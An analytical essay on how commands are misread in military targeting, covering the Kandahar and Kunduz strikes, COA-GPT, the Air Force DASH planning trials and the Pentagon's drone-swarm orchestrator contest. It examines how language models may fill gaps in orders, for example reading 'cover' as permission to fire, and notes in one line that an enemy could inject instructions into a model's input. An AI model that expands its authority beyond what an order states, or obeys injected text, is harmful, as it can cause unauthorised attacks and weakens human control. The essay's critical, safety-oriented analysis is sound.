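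### What a readback compares

Both strikes involved three steps between the place the controller meant and the place the weapon hit.

| Step | Kandahar, 2001 | Kunduz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The controller turns the intended place into a number | Wrong, by the battery account | Right |
| The crew receives the number he sent | Apparently right | Right |
| The crew aims at the place the number marks | Apparently right | Wrong |

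A readback checks only the second step, whether the target is given as coordinates or as a description. If the navigator had repeated "arched gate on the north side", the controller would have recognised his own words and approved them.

The crew could also check the third step by reading back the coordinates of the gun's aim point from the fire control system. In Kunduz these would have differed from the controller's coordinates by about 440 metres, based on the bearings and distances in the US investigation (Central Command gives roughly 400). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that passing on the compound's coordinates could have alerted the commander. Somebody can check the first step only by comparing the coordinates with independent knowledge of the place, such as a map or a view of the ridge.

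### What software could check, and what it could hide

A warning when the target is near the sender would have caught the 2001 error. The Pentagon spokesman estimated the bomb's blast radius at 4,000 feet, about 1.2 kilometres, and said the troops were calling strikes close to their own position. A warning set at that distance would sound for many correct requests, and controllers would learn to dismiss it. Software could instead block targets within a few metres of the sender, which are almost never intended, until the controller enters the location again. The receiver could also have labelled the number "own position" or started with a blank target field.

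This warning would not have helped in Kunduz. The correct target, the NDS building, was 506 metres from the police compound and the hospital was 928 metres from it, so any distance that triggered the warning for the hospital would also have triggered it for the NDS building. The warning also requires the system to know where friendly troops are. In June 2014 a B-1B bomber killed five US soldiers and an Afghan soldier. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014) attributes the deaths to misunderstandings between the ground force and the aircrew.

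Two other automatic checks would have suited the Kunduz strike. Software could keep the controller's original coordinates and block firing if the aim point is more than, say, 50 metres away, until the controller approves the new coordinates. It could also compare the target with the no-strike list, but it would have to use the aim point, because the controller's coordinates were for the NDS building. Neither check would have helped in 2001, when the bomb went to the requested coordinates and no list of protected sites would have included a temporary command post. Until headquarters changed the US planning process in late October 2015, it did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list.

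A shared image with the target marked could have exposed both errors. In 2001 the mark would have appeared on the controller's position. In Kunduz, the Afghans who had supplied the description could have said whether the T-shaped building in the image was the one they meant. The commander and controller had never seen the target, so their approval of the image would have been little evidence that it showed the right building.

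Automation can also remove safeguards that people provide unintentionally. A direct link from the receiver to the bomber would prevent misheard digits, but the controller would no longer read the coordinates aloud and might miss a chance to notice that they were his own position. Software that combined the coordinates with the description and displayed only the best match could have chosen the hospital because of its north gate, and nobody would have seen the conflict that worried the camera operator. Showing both compounds, the distance between them and the evidence for each would be safer. The crew asked what "soften the target" meant, but a language model could turn the phrase into a precise fire mission without asking.

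The designer must also decide what happens when the no-strike list fails to load, as it did that night. Blocking all fire without the list could leave troops under attack with no support, while allowing all fire would remove the list's protection when communications are worst. A workable compromise would allow fire at people who are attacking friendly troops but block strikes on buildings until headquarters has checked the aim point by voice. The gunship over Kunduz still had a working radio, which its crew used to send headquarters the hospital's coordinates a minute before firing.

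## AI that drafts battle plans: COA-GPT and the US Air Force trials

Software that accepts only a formal order language would have rejected the Kunduz controller's request to "soften the target" because the phrase names no action from an agreed list. A large language model accepts any wording and can write a complete plan from it. Published trials have measured whether such plans would work, but none appears to have checked that they were what the commander wanted.

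### Orders in a fixed grammar

Battle Management Language (BML) is a family of artificial languages for orders and reports, meant to let command systems, simulations and robots process an order without a person retyping it. A simulation standards body approved work on a coalition version in 2006 and later set out to replace it with C2SIM, the format that Sketch-Thru-Plan's newer kits can produce.

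One BML grammar, which the researchers Schade and Hieb developed, puts the parts of an order in a fixed sequence. The brigade commander's order about the bridge would look roughly like this:

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Move |
| Who gives the order | 2nd Brigade |
| Who carries it out | B Company |
| Where | To Bridge 3 |
| When | Start now, finish by 1900 |
| Why | In order to enable the river crossing |
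| Label | Order 12 |

Software can check that an order has every required part, that B Company exists and that only one bridge has the given number. The sender can't write "that company" and leave the receiver to work out which one it is. But if the sender enters the wrong company, the order is still valid and the software passes it on.

The grammar has a place for an order's purpose, which a symbol on a Sketch-Thru-Plan map lacks, but it holds only a short phrase in agreed terms. A commander might want to add that the company should look for a ford if the bridge is down but stay out of the next battalion's sector. The language would need ways to express the condition and the limit, and every country's software would have to interpret them identically. A simulation can also carry out "move" without using the stated purpose.

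### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lets the commander write in ordinary language. The two US Army researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. They instructed it to act as a commander's assistant and gave it excerpts from Army doctrine on forms of attack and defence.

The commander describes the objective and terrain in text, and the software adds the type and position of every known unit on both sides. One version also takes a map image. Within seconds the model produces several plans, each with a name, a stated purpose and a picture of the movements. The commander picks one, types corrections and approves the result.

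The approved plan is expressed in a formal language much smaller than BML. Each unit gets one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit. Neither command includes a purpose. In the summary, a company may be crossing a bridge to protect a flank, but its command is only to go to a set of coordinates.

### What the game test measured

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by several of its four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The enemy ground units moved to fixed positions and fired at anything in range. The score was

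score = 10 × (crossings + enemy units destroyed − crossings back − friendly units lost)

In two hypothetical plans, all 16 friendly units cross. Plan A destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten friendly units, while plan B destroys ten and loses three. Both score 230 under the formula, although a commander who needs the force for another attack the next day would probably prefer plan B. The listed scoring rules also give no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

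Without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT's best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest.

The researchers suggest that the losses occurred because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the expert and the earlier programs could redirect units throughout the battle. The test therefore measures both the quality of the plan and the ability to react, and a score so close to the expert's is impressive under that handicap. But the comparison relies on one expert, whose results varied widely over 15 games. Each version of COA-GPT produced only five plans, which the researchers ran ten times each. Since the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 runs are closer to five independent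 results than to 50.

Every plan received the same two corrections. One told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The other assigned the scout to a particular bridge, split the ground units into two groups, and sent them towards the enemy artillery. Goecks and Waytowich count the changed plans as evidence that the model followed the commander's intent, but the corrections were detailed orders, and the second named the game command to use. The test shows that the model could follow a correction, and the tactics the person wrote account for part of the higher score afterwards. To test intent, the researchers could have typed only "I need this force intact tomorrow" and checked whether the plan became more cautious.

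### Systems after COA-GPT

The Army is developing the version of COA-GPT that soldiers direct by drawing, and other US commands have their own projects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning, and Thunderforge, a 2025 pilot for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Thunderforge uses AI agents to run wargames and draft courses of action for a whole theatre of war. That is a much larger task than moving 16 units across a river, and no accuracy figures for Thunderforge seem to be public.

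*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a planner that does not depend on a language model. It simulates many alternatives while a battle is under way and searches for better starting positions. In some scenarios, the simulations can finish in time to help the decision-maker. The paper leaves open how to group the results clearly and how the decision-maker should interact with the system. These questions matter because a commander who misunderstands a group of plans can choose one that doesn't match their intent, even if every simulation is accurate.

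### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has produced the most widely quoted comparison of human and machine planners. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with military battle managers, building planning tools and testing them in simulated operations. In 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial called MASH, which combined several tools.

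| Trial | People without the tools | With the tools | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Time not given | "Seven-fold" faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people; one tool at about 70% |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
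| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | None |

The order of the runs may favour the tools. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that battle managers in DASH-1 worked through one scenario with their existing equipment, then a similar one with the new software. They had therefore already practised when they used the software. Sketch-Thru-Plan's timed comparison avoided this problem by varying which system came first.

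### DASH-2: 400 times faster, but at what?

The DASH-2 tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) is the origin of the claim that they were 400 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the joint Air Force and Space Force team behind the trials, gave reporters the times and numbers of plans shown in the table. The outlet divided one rate by the other:

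(10 plans / 8 seconds) ÷ (3 plans / 960 seconds) = 400

This comparison covers the time to produce a plan but not the time to reach a decision. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten machine plans, producing and checking them takes about ten minutes, or 61 seconds per plan. That is still about five times faster than the human rate of 320 seconds per plan, and the officer could save more time by stopping at the first good plan.

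Official figures also differ. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team running the trials, as saying that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Claude's figures give a little over three times as many. The two officers may have been describing different tools or stages of the work, but the Air Force has not published the calculations.

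Claude also said that not all of the machine plans would work. The mistakes were subtle. He told The War Zone that a tool could, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The weapon and target would look reasonable on the screen, and only someone who thought about the weather would notice the fault.

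The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". This doesn't contradict Claude, since people also produce plans that fail, but the department gives no percentage for human accuracy. It also projects that a single change to one company's algorithm, not made during the trial, would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

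If, as projected, one change would fix at least 20 of the 30 percentage points, then about two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations had the same cause. An officer who rejects one of them may find the same mistake in the next. Ten plans that share a fault therefore offer much less protection than ten plans made by people working independently.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, with a new problem every three minutes, and far more than anyone can read. In practice, the battle manager would look at the few that the software ranked highest. Ohlund said the ranking took account of the commander's intent, which makes it more important than the number of options. But no published score measures how often the commander would have ranked the same plan first.

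### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to building whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. US, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

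The Air Force compared people as a group with the best tool, and hasn't published scores for the other tools or the best human crew. Seven teams took part, six from companies and one from the Air Force. Even if all seven tools were equally good, the highest score would overstate their quality. If each tool had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and 30 plans from each were judged, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, so the best tool almost certainly did better than the people in this scenario, but a buyer shouldn't expect 97% from a typical tool.

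Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants, who normally work with classified performance data, had to use unclassified substitutes. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them.

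The winning company had also done a lot of work on the documents, converting the data to a common form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something its software could use. The published time of under a minute seems to leave out this preparation. The work may be worthwhile if the same data serves for months, but in a fast-changing campaign somebody would have to keep redoing it.

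The other weakness was that the simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved a weapon that could not see through cloud. A score from a trial with little weather is weaker evidence of whether the companies had fixed that kind of mistake.

Some of these conditions are realistic, because wars produce unfamiliar problems that junior staff have to solve under pressure. DASH-3 provides good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help such people, but little evidence that the tool would beat experienced staff working on their own systems.

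No full paper on DASH-3 appears to be public, so outsiders can't check how many plans the judges assessed, what they counted as valid, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but he did not describe how the team checked for them.

An older experiment handled the comparison better. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a planning aid from the early 2000s that produced detailed schedules from a commander's sketched course of action. The researchers took five scenarios from Army exercises and presented the human and machine schedules in the same visual style. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded them about the same, although CADET took around 20 minutes and the human staff about 16 person-hours. A person had already chosen the basic plan, so CADET had less of the commander's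 intent to work out.

### Later trials

In May 2026, MASH linked three kinds of tool: one recommended what to do about a target, one chose the weapon, and one added the support needed to carry out the attack. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and now completed five or six. This is one user's account, and the team had gained a week's practice in between. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

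Linking tools makes the missing quality scores more important, because an error in one step passes to the next. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for developing a plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, and errors were independent and went uncorrected, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. Battle managers check the results between steps, so the real figure should be higher.

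The next trial took place in July 2026, according to the official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The account mentions changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario but gives no results for speed or validity. Ohlund says future trials will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Several plans may be valid for such problems, and the best one depends on what the commander values.

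### A valid plan can be the wrong plan

None of the published DASH results measures whether plans matched the commander's intent. The DASH-3 documents included an intent statement, and the Air Force says a course of action should fit the intent, but the scores cover only whether plans were viable and tactically valid. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her remark is consistent with the 97% figure, because a workable plan can still need many changes.

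Suppose a commander wants to stop a raid but keep most of the fighters back for a larger attack that night. A plan that sends every fighter may be valid in every detail and destroy the whole raid. It would count as a success under DASH-3's published measure, even though it would leave the commander without fighters for the night attack.

The 34% from the battalion experiment cannot serve as a baseline for DASH because those company commanders had to respond to changed circumstances and their own commander judged the answers. The Air Force could still use a similar method by having the officer who wrote the intent statement rank ten valid plans without seeing the machine's ranking. It could then measure how closely the two rankings agreed, using the rank correlation from the law-enforcement study, and count how often both put the same plan first.

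### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The Air Force relies on a person to reject bad plans, which leaves more room for correction than sending orders straight to vehicles. This safeguard is weaker if people show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. The War Zone mentions a test of cockpit AI in which a pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

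There is little evidence from military users. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, says neither tendency has been tested enough with military decision aids. It hypothesizes that cadets will show more automation bias than the public, partly because they are under pressure to decide quickly and have limited technical knowledge of how AI fails. Cadets are a useful group to study, but they lack the experience that might help a senior planner notice a bad recommendation.

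The closest experimental evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with AI advice. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the slides. The researchers counted automation bias only when a participant changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after receiving wrong AI advice.

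*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the same problem, found that AI advice did lead people into errors they were unlikely to make alone. Time pressure significantly increased their reliance on the advice. A common measure of such reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice runs from 0, when a person ignores the AI, to 1, when the person adopts its answer. Someone who starts at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. Heavy reliance is useful when the advice is good, and in this study the AI seemed to offset some of the harm that time pressure did to performance. But people also moved closer to the AI's estimate when it was wrong.

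Battle managers may behave differently from people judging cell percentages on slides, because a weapon choice depends on many conditions that a planner can check separately, rather than on a single visual judgement. But checking them takes time, and the DASH organisers deliberately kept time short. Henley reports that operators' trust in the tools rose during DASH-3, which is a benefit only if they trusted the good plans more than the bad ones.

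A more accurate tool can still be safer when people check it less carefully. If 30% of a tool's plans are invalid and officers catch nine in ten of them, 3% of all its plans are invalid and get through. If only 3% of a better tool's plans are invalid and officers catch half of them, 1.5% get through. But this calculation covers only faults that make a plan invalid. If the tool's valid plans often miss the commander's purpose, officers who trust it more could approve more of those plans, and the validity score would not change.

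The Air Force could measure this by planting faulty plans among the good ones and counting how many the battle managers reject, with and without a deadline. It already collects data on operators' performance and workload, but has published no such count. Some of the planted plans should contain technical mistakes, such as using an infrared weapon in cloud. Others should be workable but contrary to the intent statement, such as a plan that wins the engagement by using the aircraft the commander wanted to save.

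## The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: plain-language orders to a drone fleet

In the Air Force trials, software drafted plans and a battle manager decided what to do with them. The Pentagon also wants software, which it calls an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that turns a commander's order into instructions that drones and robot boats carry out. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for prototypes. A commander might say, "Cover the bridge until second platoon is across." The software would have to determine whether "cover" means watching the bridge or shooting at whoever threatens it.

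### A contest in sprints

Ukrainian units use an operator for each drone, and US commanders can't spare that many troops, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. The US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) organise the $100M challenge. DAWG took over from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a delivery goal in August 2025.

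The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by the machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

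Companies had 12 days to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of hearing the result, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. The rounds, called sprints, get steadily harder, and a company that fails one leaves the contest. *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest during Pentagon* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, lists five phases, the first using only software and later ones using real vehicles. Later phases also cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The published description doesn't define "launch to termination", but for an expendable attack drone it would presumably include the strike.

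The entrants supply only software, which must work with existing vehicles and obey constraints the operator sets. NextGen Defense adds that the software must keep working without GPS, communications or a cloud connection. The guidance Breaking Defense quotes also requires a realistic display of which links are working and what the vehicles are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control". On *John S. McCain*, the helmsman believed that nobody could steer the ship, although it could be steered from another console. A drone operator could make the opposite mistake by believing he controls vehicles that no longer receive his orders.

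The organisers planned to finish the contest in about six months. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department announced on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest ends. An official from the department's unmanned-systems office spoke for the programme. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes that office the single integrator for all unmanned programmes, so the winning software could spread widely. No winner or test score appears to be public yet.

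ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and works with a range of vehicles. Neither account mentions counting misread orders. This matters because software can reduce workload by prompting the operator for clarification less often, even when an order is unclear.

### Who entered

The Pentagon has not named the entrants. Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and from a bid document it reviewed.

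| Company or team | Reported role of the AI model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Intuition, with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI | An OpenAI model translates voice commands | Selected |
| A second defence company's bid that lists OpenAI | An OpenAI model translates voice commands | Selected |
| SpaceX and xAI | Not reported | Selected |
| Palantir | Not reported | Selected |
| Google | Not reported | Selected, then withdrew |
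| Anthropic | Claude translates intent and coordinates the drones | Not selected |

The rows may overlap, since the reports don't say whether Palantir leads its own bid. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) revealed on 16 February that Elon Musk's companies had entered. Three days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called xAI the only leading AI lab to bid, but the later reports about Google and Anthropic contradict this.

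Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the contest, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The longer text in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* adds that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid", which seems to conflict with the report that the organisers had already selected its bid. The records don't show how much the review influenced the decision.

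Google continued its military work after the withdrawal. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* describes an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The agreement says the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions.

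Anthropic applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on the use of its models, one of which rules out fully autonomous weapons. The company thought its bid respected that limit because a person could monitor the drones and stop them if necessary. That argument is reasonable for a drone in radio contact, but the contest requires software that also works when jamming cuts the link and nobody can stop the drone. Bloomberg could not find out why the organisers rejected the bid.

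### Translation and targeting

OpenAI's model would only turn voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority, according to two people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory. OpenAI submitted no bid of its own, and two existing partners had chosen its open-source model. The spokesperson said OpenAI would make sure that any use of its tools followed its policies. That may be difficult to enforce, because a partner can run an open-source model on its own computers, where OpenAI can't observe it.

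A graphic in the Applied Intuition bid describes the role a little differently. It puts OpenAI's software in a box titled "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines, and labels it as providing command and control for "Mission Control". Noda AI's software would then direct the drones. This arrangement is compatible with a translation role, but the graphic doesn't show where that role ends.

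Translation is arguably a separate task with less risk. Designers can restrict a translator to a short list of outputs, as COA-GPT's developers did with its two commands. If the list contains only "move", "hold" and "watch", no misreading can produce an order to fire. Another program can reject any instruction that breaks the operator's limits, such as one that sends a drone into a forbidden area. Translation is also easier to test than a whole mission, because people can write down the correct instruction for each of a thousand orders and count how often the translator's output differs. Even defence officials who were alarmed by the idea of chatbots in weapons told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation.

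A model with no targeting authority can still cause a wrong attack, because an order's words often determine the target. If a commander says "strike the truck at the north crossing" and the model writes "south", the drones attack a truck that nobody chose. If he wants third platoon's drone to attack and the model assigns second platoon's, the attack may come from a direction that puts friendly troops in the line of fire. If he says "track" and the model writes "attack", the drones carry out an attack he never ordered. In Kunduz, the interpreter who relayed the description also had no authority to choose a target, but the description helped the gunship crew settle on the hospital.

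The seriousness of the problem depends on how much the order leaves out. The Pentagon's example "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where USV means unmanned surface vessel, is nearly complete. A model could still substitute nautical miles, which would send the boats 9.26 kilometres, but a simple check on the numbers would catch this. A one-word command such as "left", which UAS Vision mentions, doesn't specify whether it means the operator's left or the vehicle's.

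Another official example tells craft to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to determine what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't say what the craft should do if one crosses. A model that fills the gap with "attack it" has made a scope error, even though its output reproduces every word of the order correctly.

David Strachan, who writes about undersea drones, makes a similar objection in *Team Players*. He says language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and a small change in phrasing can change the meaning. He also warns that an enemy could insert instructions into the material the model reads. He concludes that people must explicitly state any authority to act and be able to withdraw it, and that the software should never infer it.

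Accounts of the same test can also differ on who chose the target. In a January 2026 experiment called Swarm Forge, one drone led three others in attacks on simulated tanks. The Pentagon's narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both may be true if the operator picked the tanks and the drone then had to recognise them, but a mistake at either step would have led to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

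Using a model to translate orders is therefore safer than letting it control a swarm only if the model is limited to a short list of outputs, a person sees the exact target, and firing requires a separate approval. If the model can fill in a target or verb missing from the order and the drones act on the result, limiting its job to translation provides little protection.

### "Cover the bridge until second platoon is across"

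Suppose a commander says this into a headset and touches a map on which two bridges cross the same river 400 metres apart.

Capture can fail if he presses the microphone button late and loses the first word. Recognition can fail on a word that seems minor. If the software drops "until", the text reads, "Cover the bridge second platoon is across." This one error in eight words removes the order's end condition and makes it seem to report that the platoon has already crossed.

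The software combines the words with the touch at the fusion stage. On a 1:50,000 map the two bridges are eight millimetres apart, less than the width of many fingertips. Both are bridges, so QuickSet's check for conflicting features can't distinguish between them.

The software must first determine what "cover" means. It can mean watching the bridge and reporting, or giving covering fire to protect the platoon. An unarmed drone can only watch, but in a mixed fleet the choice of drone could accidentally determine how the order is interpreted. The software might assign an armed drone because it is the nearest one free, then treat "cover" as permission to shoot. US Army doctrine gives the word another meaning, in which a covering force operates independently of the main body and fights to protect it.

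The same problem arises with an armed vehicle. Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026) reports that the Australian company Breaker Industries is developing voice control of drones for the crew of the Boxer armoured vehicle. The company's co-founder says a crew could one day also tell the turret to watch an arc. Some Boxer turrets carry a 30-millimetre cannon, so watching an arc would also mean aiming a gun at it.

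"Second platoon" is also incomplete, since every company in a battalion normally has one. The platoon's planned route would probably identify both the platoon and the bridge, if the plan is current.

The hardest word to interpret may be "across". The software needs a sensor to detect when the platoon is across, such as position reports from the vehicles or a camera on a drone. Suppose the platoon has four vehicles 50 metres apart and the bridge is 100 metres long. If the software treats the leader's position as the platoon's, it will end the cover when the first vehicle leaves the bridge. The second vehicle will then be halfway over, and the fourth will still be 50 metres short of the bridge.

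Waiting for all four vehicles is safer but can fail in another way. If one breaks down on the near bank, the condition is never met. If jamming blocks the position reports, the drone gets no confirmation that the platoon has crossed. Staying too long wastes some battery if the drone is only watching. But if it has permission to fire, it keeps that permission after the reason for it has gone, perhaps as another friendly unit or a group of civilians reaches the bridge.

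Execution therefore needs a time limit as well as the end condition. The commander could approve execution for 20 minutes, after which the drone may keep watching but needs new approval before it fires.

### What the commander should see

Instead of reading the order back, a useful confirmation replaces each ambiguous phrase with the specific thing the drones will do.

| Part of the order | What the screen should show |
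|---|---|
| "Cover" | Watch and report; weapons off |
| "The bridge" | North Bridge outlined, with South Bridge visible nearby |
| "Second platoon" | The four vehicles of B Company's second platoon, highlighted |
| "Until … is across" | All four vehicles past a line drawn on the far bank; ask again after 20 minutes |
| Which drones (not stated) | Drones 3 and 5, both with 50 minutes of battery |
| What to do if the link fails (not stated) | Keep watching with weapons off, then return at 20% battery |

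The screen should mark the entries that the software supplied, because the commander never said them and has the most reason to check them. It should also show the rejected bridge, because a close-up of North Bridge alone would look right to a commander who had forgotten that there were two bridges.

A commander under fire may not be able to look at a screen, which is one reason to use voice. The software could instead say, "Drones three and five will watch North Bridge, weapons off, until all four B Company vehicles are on the far bank." This takes several seconds to hear, but it exposes most of the likely mistakes.

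An order to fire should have to meet stricter requirements than an order to move or watch. In a fictional scene that opens Strachan's article, an officer tells underwater drones to "interrogate" a contact, examines the image they return, and then orders a strike by giving the contact's label and an authorisation code. The software can't mistake the first order for the second, because the first has no code. The officer's phrases are also much closer to a formal order language than to ordinary speech. Plain language may suit orders to move or watch better than orders to strike.

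### How software can decide when to ask

A commander can't review six entries for every order, so the software needs a way to choose which points to raise. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed one, called KnowNo, for household and laboratory robots. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action above a threshold and asks for help unless exactly one remains.

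The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many answers to keep. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the method only measures how low a score the model sometimes gives the correct answer.

Suppose developers collect 99 orders and a person marks the correct reading of each. They write down the probability that the model gave to the correct reading and sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest. For a guarantee of 90%, they use the tenth-lowest number as the threshold. In general, with n past orders and an allowed miss rate ε, the threshold is the number at position

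k = ε × (n + 1), rounded down

counting from the lowest. Here k is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

If a new order is the same kind as the other 99, the score of its correct reading is equally likely to land in any of 100 places: below all 99 numbers, in one of the 98 gaps between them, or above them all. Ten of those places are below the tenth-lowest number, so the software discards the correct reading at most 10% of the time.

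Suppose the tenth-lowest score is 0.15 and the lowest is 0.05. The lowest score sets the stricter threshold needed for a 99% guarantee. The model then assigns these invented probabilities to four readings of the bridge order.

| Reading | Probability | Kept for 90% | Kept for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch North Bridge | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Covering fire at North Bridge | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Watch South Bridge | 0.08 | No | Yes |
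| Covering fire at South Bridge | 0.06 | No | Yes |

At the 90% setting, two readings remain, both about North Bridge, so the software can ask one short question: "Watch only, or fire if the enemy attacks?" At the 99% setting, all four readings remain, so it must also ask which bridge. The method doesn't determine which setting to use. As in the first section's rule for asking, that depends on how serious a mistake would be, and an order that might involve weapons justifies the stricter setting.

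### What the guarantee covers

The correct reading is guaranteed to stay on the list at least 90% of the time, over many orders and many possible sets of calibration data. If the commander always picks the correct reading when asked, the final action is also right at least 90% of the time.

Among the orders carried out without a question, fewer than 90% may be right. Suppose the software asks about 40 orders in 100 and acts at once on the other 60, giving nobody a chance to object. All ten permitted mistakes could be among those 60, in which case only 50 of them, or 83%, would be right.

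The average can also hide a weakness on the orders that matter most. If 90% of orders are about movement and the software keeps the correct reading for 95% of them, it needs to keep it for only 45% of the remaining orders, which might be strikes, to reach 90% overall:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

Developers can fix this by calibrating each kind of order separately, but then each kind needs its own data. To guarantee 99.9% for strike orders, the level required in the first section's high-stakes example, they would need at least 999 such orders, each labeled with its correct reading. With fewer, the formula gives k = 0, and the software can meet the guarantee only by keeping every reading.

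The correct reading must also be on the model's list. A model that proposes only watching and covering fire cannot offer the commander a covering force. KnowNo includes an option for "something not listed here", which helps if the model assigns it a high enough probability.

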